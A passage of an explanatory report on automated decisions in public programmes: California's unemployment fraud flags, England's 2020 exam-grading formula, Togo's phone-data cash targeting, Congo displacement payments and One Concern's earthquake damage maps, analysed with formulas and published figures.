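EDD could have used the same flags with much less harm. In *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (2021), the Legislative Analyst's Office suggested warning flagged claimants and giving them three weeks to verify their identity before stopping their payments. The software would have made just as many mistakes, but honest people who verified in time would not have lost any income.

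The three-week delay would have cost about $870 million if all of the other 500,000 claimants were impostors and collected every week. This figure uses EDD's average benefit of about $282 a week plus the $300 a week that Congress had just added. It is less than 5 per cent of the $19.5 billion that EDD had already paid to flagged claimants. On the same assumptions, stopping payments withheld about $1.05 billion from the 600,000 legitimate claimants over those three weeks. EDD could pay them later, but many needed the money for rent and food that month.

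Suspending claims in bulk also went beyond what Pondera had designed its alerts to do, at least in Washington. The design document there described them as signs of unusual behaviour that "warrant further review". Thomson Reuters states on its website that its Fraud Detect product, which EPIC believes is the same system, may not be used as a factor in deciding eligibility for government benefits. This is a disclaimer under credit-reporting law, not a technical finding. A tool that finds cases for investigators can still be useful even if more than half its flags are wrong, because an investigator can clear an honest person before any payment stops.

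### How California uses the tools now

In February 2022 the Legislative Analyst's Office advised lawmakers to reject two proposed Thomson Reuters contracts, partly because ID.me had made the software less necessary. EDD kept using it. According to the edition of EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment* signed in February 2025, the software now screens new claims mainly for risks other than a false identity, such as a suspicious mailing address or a claimant in jail. It also helps staff check the identity of people who apply on paper or by phone.

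| Period | Unemployment claims EDD credits the software with preventing | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 703,378 | $6.1 billion |
| 2021 | 247,220 | $4.4 billion |
| 2022 | 50,725 | $126 million |
| January to November 2023 | 21,837 | $62 million |
| January to September 2024 | 5,526 | $19 million |

The federal programme ended in September 2021, and online applicants now have to pass an identity check first, so the steep fall does not mean that the software got worse. For disability insurance, EDD reviews the claimants and medical providers whom the software flags before deciding whether to act. In June 2026, EDD's website still listed Thomson Reuters among its fraud-analytics vendors.

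Identity checks have changed more. In August 2025 EDD began moving unemployment claimants from ID.me to Socure. Socure uses AI to assess signs of risk, including the claimant's device and whether the internet connection is domestic or foreign, according to Route Fifty's *California rolls out AI-powered ID verification for benefits* (2025). By June 2026 Socure covered everyone applying online for unemployment, disability or family-leave benefits, and EDD (2026) reported that more than 80 per cent of customers completed the check within seconds. People whom Socure cannot verify go to ID.me and then, if necessary, to trained staff, according to EDD's *Strengthening Security and Access with Smarter Identity Verification*.

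A bill, AB 1350, would require EDD to assess its fraud tools every two years instead of every year, starting in 2027. It was still in committee in February 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1350*.

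## Exam grades by formula in England in 2020

The British government cancelled England's school exams in March 2020, and a formula took their place. It applied to A levels, which many pupils take at 18 to get into university, and to GCSEs, which they take at 16. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, published every step of the calculation in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), whereas California withheld the workings of its fraud software. Outsiders can therefore work out how much a pupil's grade depended on their school's past results.

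### What the exams had supplied

Even in a normal year, exam boards use statistics to keep grades steady. They predict the national results in each subject from the pupils' earlier attainment, then set the grade boundaries using that prediction and the judgement of senior examiners who read a range of scripts. Each pupil's grade then depends on their own marks. When the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled the exams on 18 March, the boards could still predict the national results but had no exam marks for grading individual pupils.

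Little else could replace the exams. England had just finished moving all exams to the end of its courses, and most pupils had sat no formal assessment before that summer. Some had completed coursework, but the exam boards had not checked the marking.

On 31 March Williamson told Ofqual to apply one standard across all schools and, as far as possible, to keep the spread of grades similar to earlier years, according to the Department for Education's *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, Ofqual's head. Ofqual's own first aim was to give pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved in the exams. These goals differ because a method can match the previous year's national totals exactly while giving thousands of pupils each other's grades.

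### Teachers' grades and rankings

Ofqual asked schools to estimate the grade each pupil would most likely have got in each subject if teaching and exams had gone ahead, and to rank the pupils at each grade. In earlier research, about half of teachers' predictions were right, a third were too high and a sixth were too low. Teachers seemed better at ranking pupils, since the correlation between predicted and actual grades ranged from 0.76 to 0.85. Ofqual therefore relied on the rankings and, for most pupils, did not use the teachers' grades.

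Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how a pupil would do on a good day. Even careful predictions can produce too many high grades overall. Suppose each of ten pupils has a 60 per cent chance of a B and a 40 per cent chance of a C. B is the most likely grade for each pupil, and the teacher can't know which of them would miss it, so an honest teacher submits ten Bs, although an exam would probably have produced about six.

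Ofqual considered predicting each pupil's grade from that pupil's own earlier results, such as GCSEs. It rejected this because the correlation with A-level results was only 0.57 to 0.71, and because deciding grades purely from historical data might be "akin to profiling". Instead it predicted how many of each grade a school would get, using the results of people who had already left the school, and used the teachers' ranking to decide which pupils got them.

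### The formula

For each school j and grade k, the formula is

$$P_{kj} = c_{kj} + r_j\,(q_{kj} - p_{kj})$$

P is the predicted share of 2020 pupils who get grade k or higher. The starting point, c, is the share of pupils who did so at the same school in the same subject in earlier years, which were 2017 to 2019 for A levels.

The part in brackets adjusts for a stronger or weaker year group. Ofqual divided pupils nationally into ten bands by their GCSE results and calculated how often pupils in each band got each A-level grade. It used those rates to predict the results of the school's 2020 pupils, q, and of its earlier pupils, p. If the 2020 pupils had better GCSE results than the earlier ones, q was larger than p and the school's prediction rose. Ofqual also calculated the share of pupils in each group whom it could match to their GCSE results, and used the lower share as the weight r.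 If either share was 0, r was 0 and the school's prediction was the same as its past results.

In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7 per cent of a school's past pupils got a B or higher. Based on national rates, the predicted share is 43.7 per cent for this year's pupils and 38.3 per cent for the past ones. The share of this year's pupils with matched records, r, is 31 out of 35, or 0.89. The school's prediction is therefore 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5 per cent. That is 16.6 of the 35 pupils, so the 17 highest-ranked get at least a B. By the same method, the pupil ranked last fails, whatever grade the teacher submitted, largely because four of the school's 89 past pupils failed.

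The boards then placed all pupils on a national scale and moved the grade boundaries to bring the results in each subject close to its national prediction. This could change the grade of a pupil just above or below a boundary.

### One outstanding pupil

The formula could deny an outstanding pupil an A*, the top grade, even if her teacher ranked her first. In an invented example, a school has 20 pupils taking an A level this year and had 60 over the previous three years. None of those 60 got an A*. All the pupils have matched records, so r is 1. If this year's group has the same spread of GCSE results as the earlier ones, q equals p and the formula predicts no A* grades.

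Her own GCSEs may not be enough to change this. Suppose they put her in the top national band, while everyone else, this year and before, is in the fifth. In Ofqual's illustrative figures, 36.1 per cent of pupils in the top band get an A*, compared with 0.5 per cent in the fifth. The earlier groups' predicted share, p, is therefore 0.5 per cent, and this year's is

$$q = \frac{36.1 + 19 \times 0.5}{20} \approx 2.3\%$$

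The formula now predicts that 1.8 per cent of the class, or 0.36 of a pupil, will get an A*. A class needed a prediction of at least half a pupil to receive an A*, so she still gets an A at best. If another pupil with equally strong GCSEs replaced a classmate, the prediction would rise to 0.71 of a pupil and the school would get one A*, which would go to the pupil the teacher ranked first.

The last step, the national adjustment, could have raised her grade if she was close enough to the boundary. But the exam boards moved boundaries to reach a national total, and her own work could affect her grade only through the ranking, where she was already first.

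### The advantage of a small class

Ofqual considered the formula too unreliable for small groups. It measured a group's size by the harmonic mean of the number of pupils this year and the total number in the historical data:

$$H = \left(\frac{0.5}{n_{\text{this year}}} + \frac{0.5}{n_{\text{past}}}\right)^{-1}$$

If H was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the formula alone set the school's mix of grades. In between, Ofqual combined the two and gave the formula more weight as H rose. At a school that entered the same number of pupils for an A level every year, H was one and a half times the class size. A class of three therefore kept its teacher's grades, a class of six had its teacher's grades weighted at 60 per cent, and a class of ten or more got the formula. Schools with no past results in a subject also kept their teachers' grades.

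Those grades were generous on average, so pupils in small classes gained. Results rose most in subjects that schools usually teach to only a few pupils.

| A-level subject | Schools whose pupils kept their teachers' grades | Change in share of grades at A or above, 2019 to 2020 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 69.7% | +13.3 |
| Music | 68.9% | +16.5 |
| French | 51.2% | +9.6 |
| Physics | 16.6% | +3.2 |
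| Mathematics | 9.1% | +0.8 |
| Psychology | 8.3% | +0.5 |

Ofqual had expected this. It could have balanced the national totals by lowering grades in larger classes, but decided not to penalise those pupils for generous grading at other schools.

The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points at private schools, to 48.6 per cent, and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges, to 20.8 per cent. Class size probably explains part of this gap, though Ofqual did not break the figures down by class size. Ofqual noted that changes differ between types of school every year, but the differences had been smaller in 2019, when the changes ranged from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 0.8. State comprehensives gained only 2.0 points, but from a low base, so their proportional gain was close to that of private schools and well above that of colleges.

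### The test on 2019 results

Since nobody had sat the 2020 exams, Ofqual tested its method by using earlier years to predict the 2019 results. It tried eleven versions, and the one it chose was among the most accurate. Excluding schools with fewer than ten entries, more than 90 per cent of predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. At GCSE, more than 90 per cent of predictions were within one grade in 12 of 22 subjects, and the figure was 99 per cent in English and mathematics.

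Being within one grade is a lenient standard. Giving everyone a B would have met it for 68 per cent of A-level entries in 2019. A one-grade error can also matter to a pupil, who may lose a university place that depends on a B by getting a C.

The rankings were a bigger weakness in the test. Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it ranked pupils by their actual exam marks, information that only an exam can provide. The test therefore measured how well the formula predicted each school's mix of grades, but not how well the whole system would identify the pupils who had earned them. Ofqual wrote that the only limitation of using real marks was that some pupils had equal marks, although it acknowledged elsewhere that its accuracy figures assume correct rankings. A more realistic test would have ranked the 2019 pupils by the grades their teachers had predicted for university applications,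 though not everyone applies and many pupils would have tied.

Ofqual also found that the formula matched pupils' real grades about as often as ordinary marking produces the grade a senior examiner would give. This comparison has the same problem with the rankings. In addition, pupils who suspect a marking error can normally ask for a review of their script, but they could not do so in 2020 because there were no scripts.

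### Results day and the reversal

Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. Of 718,276 grades, 39.1 per cent were lower than the teacher's grade, 58.7 per cent were the same and 2.2 per cent were higher. About 25,000 were lower by two grades or more. National results still improved, with 27.6 per cent of grades at A or above, up from 25.2 per cent in 2019.

Any method that met the minister's target would have lowered a great many grades, so the 39 per cent does not measure the formula's mistakes. Turning the teachers' grades into the 2019 results would have taken about 52 steps down for every 100 entries, counting a drop from A to B as one step. A school's past results helped determine which pupils lost out.

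The next day, the president and a vice-president of the Royal Statistical Society (2020) asked the official statistics watchdog to review the models used across the United Kingdom. On 17 August, after four days of protest, Ofqual and the government stopped treating the calculated grades as final. Each pupil would now receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The same rule applied to GCSEs, whose results came out on 20 August. Regulators abandoned their algorithms because of "significant inconsistencies" in the results, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR’s review of the use of models* (2021).

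### What happened with teachers' grades

Ofqual had argued that unadjusted teachers' grades would be unfair in two ways. Pupils from 2020 would have an advantage over those from 2019 and 2021 when competing for the same jobs and university places. Within 2020, pupils with generous teachers would get higher grades than equally good pupils with cautious teachers. Schools had no shared training or checks that spring to make their standards consistent.

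Earlier data also supported the concern that teachers' estimates were generous. In 2011 the exam board AQA had teachers' estimates for 332,300 pupils taking GCSE English. Teachers estimated that 77 per cent of these pupils would achieve grade C or above, but only 65 per cent did.

The reversal produced the inflation that Ofqual had predicted. Teachers had graded 37.7 per cent of A-level entries at A or above, and the formula had raised only 2.2 per cent of grades, so under the new rule the final share must have been between 37.7 and about 40 per cent. That was an increase of at least 12 points in one year, compared with a change of about one point in 2019.

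The effects lasted beyond that summer. In December 2020, Ofqual's acting head wrote that the regulator expected results in 2021 to look very similar to those of 2020 (Stacey, 2020, *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP*). Pupils would need to show less knowledge for a given grade than in 2019. For anyone who uses grades to predict later performance, this was a recording change, because an A no longer stood for the same level of attainment.

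The inflation does not show that the formula had given each pupil the right grade. Some teachers correctly expected their pupils to beat the school's past results, as Ofqual accepted. No one can measure how unfair the final grades were between schools, because there are no exam results to distinguish a generous teacher from a good year group. The exams offered that autumn do not fill this gap, because the pupils who sat them had chosen to and had months more to prepare.

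### Old school results or predictions about individuals

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) reviewed the models in all four nations of the United Kingdom, each of which had reissued grades based on teachers' judgements. It found that a major input was schools' past results, which reflected known differences in attainment between groups of pupils. It also found that the regulators had been very confident that a model could predict a single grade for each person in each course. The review does not say how much the past results and the regulators' confidence each contributed to the failure.

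Ofqual's evidence suggests that stale data was the smaller problem. The schools' latest results were only a year old, and the formula was more accurate with two years of results than with one, and usually slightly more accurate still with three. If results went out of date quickly, adding older years should have made the predictions worse. This test isn't conclusive, because adding years also adds pupils, which reduces random error and could hide some of the accuracy lost by using older results.

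These data were also less stale than one might expect in a pandemic. Ofqual wanted the grades pupils would have got if teaching had continued and the exams had taken place, so results from normal years reflected the right conditions. The crisis instead took away the new evidence about each pupil.

Old results misrepresented schools that were improving. Ofqual decided not to project trends forward because few schools had steady trends. In an earlier study of GCSEs, 90 per cent of schools had stable results in 2015 and 2016, and only 0.8 per cent improved by more than the national average in both years. A pupil at an improving school could lose a grade because of stale data, but there were too few such schools to explain the scale of the failure.

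The outstanding pupil's problem is different, because her school's record may be entirely accurate, and another year of results without an A* would only confirm it. The error comes from using that record to decide what she can achieve. Similarly, a formula may correctly predict that six of ten similar pupils will get Bs, but it relies on the teacher's ranking to decide which six. If the ranking is wrong, one pupil's B goes to another.

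The regulators' checks did little to catch such errors because they mostly compared groups. The regulators found that attainment gaps between richer and poorer pupils had not widened, but the Office for Statistics Regulation still considered the perception that poorer pupils had lost out a key cause of the public anger. The average gap could stay steady even if the formula unfairly held down a strong pupil's grade because of their school's weak past results.

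Few people looked at individual results before they came out. Ofqual withheld the precise details of the model until results day so that schools could not work out their grades early, according to its *Letter to heads of centre* (2020). This also prevented teachers from pointing out implausible grades in advance. The regulators relied on appeals to correct mistakes, but Williamson's letter had asked for a right of appeal for pupils who believed that the process "was not followed correctly". On that wording, a pupil had no obvious grounds for appeal if the boards had applied the formula properly but it had produced the wrong grade.

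The Office for Statistics Regulation thought that concern about large gaps between teachers' grades and final grades was predictable, and that regulators should have examined such cases as part of their quality checks. In England, the regulator could have started with the roughly 25,000 A-level results that the formula had lowered by at least two grades.

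## Cash aid in Togo targeted with phone data

When the pandemic reached Togo in March 2020, the government had no register showing who was poor. The national statistics institute surveyed thousands of people by phone during the emergency, whereas England's exam regulator had relied on schools' old results when it lost its usual evidence. Researchers used the survey answers to train a model on mobile phone records. They also had an older survey, so they could test how much worse a model trained on older data would have done.

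### From the electoral roll to the rural poor

Togo is a West African country of about 8 million people, more than half of whom live below the international poverty line. Its last census, in 2011, collected no data on wealth. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the government instead used the electoral roll, which it had updated in late 2019 and which listed each voter's home area and occupation.

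The cash programme, Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewe language), opened on 8 April 2020. People registered to vote in and around the capital, Lomé, could apply from a basic mobile phone. If the voter roll listed an informal occupation for them, such as taxi driver, hairdresser or vendor, Novissi sent the money to their phone. Men received about $20 a month and women $22.50, for three months. This first stage paid roughly 510,000 people.

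The occupation rule suited a lockdown that had stopped informal workers in the capital from earning, but it would have been a bad way to find the poorest people in the country, many of whom farm. In a simulation by Aiken and colleagues, paying informal workers first would have reached 24 per cent of the poorest people nationwide, compared with 29 per cent if names were picked at random. A newer electoral roll would not have changed this, because the mistake would have been using the rule for a new purpose.

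That autumn the government planned a second stage for the rural poor. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, financed and distributed the payments, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Togo’s Novissi Cash Transfer* (2021). The government limited this stage to the poorest 100 of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, and wanted to reach the poorest people within them. The budget could cover 29 per cent of those who registered. Men received about $13 a month and women $15.50, for five months, according to J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*.

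### How phone records became poverty scores

To choose the cantons, the researchers used existing wealth estimates for each 2.4-kilometre square. A model trained on household surveys from neighbouring countries had produced these estimates from satellite images. The researchers averaged the estimates within each canton, giving more weight to squares with more people.

To help choose individuals, the statistics institute ran a phone survey in September 2020 of people whose phone records suggested that they lived in eligible cantons. About 35 per cent of the numbers it drew led to a completed interview, and 8,915 responses were usable. The researchers gave extra weight to answers from the kinds of subscriber who seldom responded.

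The 40-minute interviews were too short to measure a household's consumption, the value of the food and other goods it uses. The researchers instead estimated it with a proxy means test, a formula that predicts consumption from facts that are easier to collect, such as possessions and family size. They had fitted the formula to an in-person survey of 6,171 households from 2018 and 2019, in which its 12 variables explained 48 per cent of the variation in consumption. They used the formula's estimate for each person in the phone survey as that person's label.

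The researchers then matched each label to the person's phone records from March to September 2020. They turned the records into roughly a thousand features, such as the number of contacts, calls at night, phone masts used and mobile payments. They used gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, to predict the labels from these features. For people left out of the training, the correlation between prediction and label was 0.41. Much of the information came from where people made their calls, since location alone gave a correlation of 0.35.

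Finally, they ran the model on every subscriber's records. A farmer nobody had surveyed could therefore already have a score when she applied in November, and Novissi paid her if the score was low enough.

The survey answers and phone records in the training data came from 2020, but the weights that converted possessions into estimated consumption came from before the pandemic. If a trader had sold nothing for months but still owned her radio and motorbike, her consumption label would not have changed.

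### How many of the poor the scores found

Exclusion error is the share of poor people whom a method fails to select, or one minus its recall. Aiken and colleagues simulated several ways of choosing whom to pay, counting the poorest 29 per cent as poor to match the budget. They judged each method against the proxy means test for the rural programme, and against consumption recorded in the older survey for a hypothetical national programme.

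| Method of choosing people | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Index of possessions | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | no data | 40% |
| Proxy means test | used as the benchmark | 37% |

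Aiken and colleagues report that the phone model reduced exclusion errors by 4 to 21 per cent compared with the geographic options the government had considered. These are relative changes. The fall from 67 to 53 per cent, for example, is 14 percentage points, or 21 per cent of 67. The low end comes from the hypothetical national programme, where errors fell from 52 to 50 per cent. In the rural programme that Togo ran, the reduction was 13 to 21 per cent.

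The phone model did worse than methods that need a full social registry, a list of households with the facts needed to score each one. It made 9 per cent more exclusion errors than the index of possessions and 35 per cent more than the proxy means test. Togo had no such registry in 2020. The comparison also favours the proxy means test, because it assumes that officials had just fitted the formula and collected every household's details.

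Paying farm workers first would have been a serious alternative to the phone model, and it needed no phone records. It would have missed six more of every 100 poor people in the rural programme but done slightly better nationally. The phone model still missed about half of the people it was meant to find.

Newer comparisons also favour household surveys where an agency can get them. In Bangladesh, phone data identified 32 per cent of the poorest households, while a proxy means test identified 52 per cent, according to Devpolicy Blog's *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (2026). Phone data were cheaper, which could matter when an agency must screen millions of people. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) used Togolese data to compare ways of setting the size of payments. Reducing poverty to 1 per cent cost 18 per cent more with satellite data alone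 than with survey data, but 24 per cent less than giving everyone the same amount.

### What an older model would have cost

Aiken and colleagues also tested what would have happened without the 2020 survey. They trained a model on the survey and phone records from 2018 and 2019, then used it to score 7,064 people from the 2020 survey. Its precision was 5 to 7 percentage points lower than the new model's. That would have removed most of the new model's eight-point advantage over paying everyone in the poorest prefectures. The loss was larger when the phone records were old as well as the model. About a fifth of the numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019, so a model could not have scored them from old records.

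The age of the data may not explain the whole loss. The older survey covered the entire country in person, while the newer one reached people in poor rural areas by phone. Even a new national survey might have produced a model that worked less well in those areas.

Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert (2024), in *Time Is (Not) Money*, followed 505 phone users in Haiti between 2018 and 2021. A model trained on the first round of data explained 19 per cent of the variation in wealth in that round and 13 per cent in the second. According to the abstract, the old model did 15 to 30 per cent worse than a newly trained one. But in the paper's results, the new model, trained on the second round, explained only 10 per cent, less than the old one. On those figures, stale training data caused none of the decline. Phone records may have become less predictive of wealth, partly because people had moved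 to apps such as WhatsApp, whose calls and messages the phone company does not log. With only 505 people, the gap between 10 and 13 per cent could also be due to chance.

### How fast a poverty test ages

More than fifty countries use proxy means tests, and most fit the formula once and keep it for years. *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) measured how this affects accuracy. The published summary covers four African countries over ten years. With current data, the tests had an average error rate of 42.4 per cent, and each year without an update added 1.7 percentage points.

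A longer draft from September 2023, marked as preliminary, gives the same yearly rise in errors for a programme that pays the poorest 30 per cent of households, but from a starting rate of 37 per cent. It uses 25 rounds of surveys conducted in Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Peru, Tanzania and Uganda between 2008 and 2019, and includes only households that took part in every round. The researchers fitted a test to three-quarters of the households and tried it on the rest. To imitate a delay, they compared predictions from the old formula and old household data with what each household consumed in a later round. Errors grew by 0.8 percentage points a year in Tanzania and 3.9 in Uganda. More complex machine-learning models lost accuracy at about the same rate.

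In such a system, both the formula and the register officials apply it to become outdated. The formula's weights come from a sample survey, which is its training data. A family may have had two more children or sold its motorbike since an official last visited, and a new formula can't correct the register.

The researchers separated the two effects by combining formulas and household facts of different ages. If u is the number of years since officials collected the household facts and v the number since they fitted the formula, the added error in percentage points is about

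$$1.85u + 0.65v - 0.15uv$$

After five years with no updates, the added error is 8.75 points. Fitting a new formula but keeping the five-year-old facts raises it to 9.25 points, so the cheaper update makes the error worse. The last term is negative because an old formula fits old facts better than a new one does. Collecting new facts and keeping the old formula cuts the added error to 3.25 points. In ordinary years, then, most of the added error comes from old information about the households rather than from stale training data.

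The better remedy is more expensive. In the median country, a sample survey to refit the formula costs about $1.3 million, and visiting every household in the register costs about $31 million. The researchers still conclude that most programmes should do both every one to three years, because paying the wrong people costs more. Programmes typically wait five to eight years. For an existing Togolese programme with little money per registered household, the same method gave an interval of six years.

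The draft also suggests that phone data might beat a proxy means test that is six or more years old, assuming that the phone method starts ten points behind. The gap in the Togo table is 13 points, so the test would have to be nearly eight years old. The phone model would also have to be up to date.

Updating a phone model takes less work, because operators record new calls every day and the agency needs new survey answers from only a sample of subscribers. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) tested models in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. Accuracy improved faster over the first 1,000 to 2,000 people surveyed than it did after that. Togo's much larger survey took two weeks. A statistical drift test can detect that people are using their phones differently, but the agency needs new survey answers to learn which of them are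 poor.

### People without phones or scores

In the 2018–19 survey, 71 per cent of rural men and 33 per cent of rural women owned a phone. Novissi paid through phones, so a person without access to one would have received nothing under any method in the table. Several people could register on one phone if each had a SIM card and a voter ID, and phone ownership had probably risen by late 2020. Aiken and colleagues found no sign that the scores wrongly excluded women more often than men, but they checked only household heads with phone data.

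The scoring method also excluded some people who had phones. About 27 per cent of registrations came from SIM cards with no outgoing calls or texts between March and September 2020. Some were probably new cards bought to apply, and others were spare cards.

Registration was a larger barrier. About 40 per cent of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72 per cent of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average, so about 29 of every 100 voters registered. Even a perfect poverty model would not have helped the other 71, but staff registering people in person might have reached some of them.

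### Privacy and gaming

Phone records show where people go and whom they call. In Togo, the researchers replaced each phone number with a code, kept the data on secure university servers and asked survey respondents for consent before linking their answers to their records. These precautions reduce the risk, but someone who obtains coded records can often still identify some of the people in them. The model also scored millions of subscribers who had not taken the survey. An agency could instead ask for consent at registration and score only the people who apply, though the program would start more slowly.

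People might also change how they use their phones to look poor. That would be easy if the agency paid whoever spent least on calls and texts. The researchers tested this rule, and it missed 68 per cent of the poor in the rural programme. A model with a thousand features is harder to game, but its decisions are also harder for rejected applicants to understand or challenge. Timing also protected Novissi, because its scores used phone records that ended in September, before registration began in November. People would have time to adapt if an agency repeated the scheme every year. They do seem to respond to cash programmes in other ways. Devpolicy Blog reports that employment in Indonesia fell by about 2 per cent in the first year after cash transfers, although that does not show that anyone was trying to qualify.

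### Losses that possessions do not show

The model's most serious weakness in an emergency is that it measures lasting poverty, while the crisis creates new poverty. In the four-country study, the correlation between predicted and actual wealth, measured by possessions, ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. For food security it was between 0.04 and 0.17, and for income it was about zero. The World Bank's data blog explains a similar failure in models that use survey data. A family's housing, education and possessions barely change when its living standards suddenly drop, so no algorithm can detect the drop from that information.

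Even new household data may not help with this. *Shooting a Moving Target* (2024) followed households in Colombia's social registry before, during and after the economic crisis of 2020. Updating the household data in the proxy means test did not improve social welfare, but loosening the eligibility threshold did, because reaching more poor families outweighed the cost of paying more families who were not poor. This seems to conflict with *Moving targets*, but its surveys all predate the pandemic. A proxy means test estimates the lasting part of a family's income, whereas the problem in Colombia was temporary changes in income.

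Togo's government had asked for help finding the poorest people, so the rural scores fit its request. For a programme meant to replace lost earnings, Aiken and colleagues suggest training a model on falls in consumption, or using phone locations to find people in the affected areas.

### Payments after attacks in eastern Congo

GiveDirectly and Flowminder, a non-profit that analyses phone data, tried the location approach in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2025. Flowminder's *Targeting mobile money cash transfers for emergency relief using call detail records* describes how they used daily phone statistics to detect people fleeing armed attacks. They did this after eight attacks in five months and reached more than 5,600 displaced subscribers. In January, 490 people received about $125 each, one week after they fled. GiveDirectly says cash aid there can take around 100 days to arrive.

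This method avoids much of the problem of stale data because it detects recent movement and does not have to estimate anyone's wealth. Veres (2025) notes in *Targeting mobile money cash transfers in the DRC* that it works only where the network covers the area before, during and after the attack. An independent evaluation summarised by GiveDirectly reports that the payment was the first help 72 per cent of recipients had received. That is good evidence of speed, but it cannot show how many displaced people had no phone or went undetected.

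Satellite images are less suited to finding sudden losses of income, though they can map damaged buildings. *Transfer Learning for Socioeconomic Estimation in Forced-Displacement Settings* (2026) uses them to estimate living conditions between household surveys in areas with refugees and displaced people. It proposes that aid agencies use the estimates to decide where to send staff to check, who could then correct a wrong prediction before it affects a family.

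### Togo builds a register

Togo has since moved towards using the kind of household data it lacked in 2020. In December 2025 the government began sending 25,000 CFA francs per household to a group of more than 700,000 people, according to allAfrica's *Togo*. Officials chose the households using data that staff had collected in the field on their housing, possessions, size and access to water and electricity. A larger programme, ASTRE, is due to receive almost nine times as much money in 2027 as in 2026 and is meant to use a national ID system and a social registry, allAfrica reports.

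By 2026 about seven in ten Togolese had enrolled in the ID system, according to the Republic of Togo's *Le Togo branché à 97 %*. An ID number helps an agency pay the right person but doesn't show whether that person is still poor. If Togo's household data age at the average rate in *Moving targets*, a test that was up to date in 2025 would miss about eight or nine more of every 100 poor households in 2030 than it did in 2025.

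## Damage predictions after earthquakes and storms

After an earthquake or a hurricane, emergency managers must send out crews within hours, often before anyone has reported from the worst-hit streets. They can estimate the damage with a simulation or an image model. A simulation combines records of which buildings stood where with the strength of the shaking, wind or flood. It can produce a map within minutes, but mistakes in the records carry over into the map. An image model grades the damage visible in satellite pictures of the disaster itself, but its developers have usually trained it on pictures of other disasters.

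### How a simulation works

Disaster models combine three kinds of information, according to the World Bank and GFDRR's *Responsible AI for Disaster Risk Management* (2021), a guide by the bank and a disaster-risk partnership it manages. They are the hazard (such as the shaking at each site), the exposure (the buildings and people there) and the vulnerability (how each type of building responds). In a simple version, the expected number of damaged buildings in a district is

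$$\hat{D} = \sum_{b \in I} p(x_b, s_b)$$

The inventory I lists the buildings. For each building b, x is its recorded features, such as age and material, and s is the strength of shaking at its site. The function p gives the probability that shaking of strength s damages a building with features x. Engineers traditionally base p on theory, laboratory tests and judgement, and check it against past earthquakes. Machine learning instead fits p to records of past damage.

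Records of past earthquake damage are limited. In *It’s Hard To Estimate Highly Improbable Things Like Earthquakes* (Mind Matters, 2020), economist Gary Smith asks what a one-storey house in Indonesia, hit by a shallow earthquake, can reveal about a four-storey block in San Francisco hit by a deep one. Checking a prediction may also take decades, because a city may wait that long for its next large earthquake, whereas Durham police had to wait two years to learn whether a forecast was right.

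### One Concern in San Francisco and Seattle

One Concern, a company founded at Stanford University, sold cities software meant to map damage block by block. Route Fifty's *Predicting earthquake damage with big data analytics* (2016) describes an early version. It combined data on soil, terrain, the age of buildings and the effects of earlier earthquakes with estimates of where people would be at a given hour. During school hours, for example, it gave priority to schools. The chief executive, Ahmad Wani, said it was "80 to 85 percent accurate" in the first moments, and that inspectors' reports and tweets would then improve the map.

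By 2019 One Concern had raised $55 million and worked with San Francisco, Seattle, the Japanese city of Kumamoto and two American states. That August the New York Times published an investigation of the company by Sheri Fink. Risk & Insurance's *Carriers Will Pay When Insurtech Doesn’t Deliver on Big Promises* (2019) summarises the findings. Much of the data the company said it used was available free, including census data, building codes and maps of ground likely to liquefy. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, offered its own damage-prediction tools.

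An official in Seattle's emergency department said major structures were missing from One Concern's analysis. In one simulation, the software ignored a large Costco warehouse because it relied mainly on residential data, Mind Matters reports. After the company added the warehouse, the University of Washington disappeared from the analysis.

*The Need for Ethical, Responsible, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Sciences* (McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues, 2021) reproduces three maps that successive versions of the software produced for the same hypothetical magnitude 7.0 earthquake near Seattle. The maps differ enormously, partly because of new data sources and partly because of programming errors, such as counting every apartment in a high-rise as a separate building. Seattle had used the original version to plan shelter for displaced residents, and had to rework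 the plans when they were nearly finished.

None of these known errors is clear evidence of stale training data. Even a residential database updated that morning would have left out the Costco, and newer data would not fix a program that counts apartments as buildings.

San Francisco was ending its contract when the investigation appeared. Seattle considered doing the same, but kept the service after One Concern found an outside funder and could offer it free. American Family Insurance was subsidising the cost, and critics objected that insurers received data and models in return. One Concern replied that it withheld its methods for competitive reasons, that its product should not replace responders' judgement and that any prediction has a margin of error. It also argued that gathering scattered public data in one place was valuable in itself, which is plausible for an emergency office with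 few analysts.

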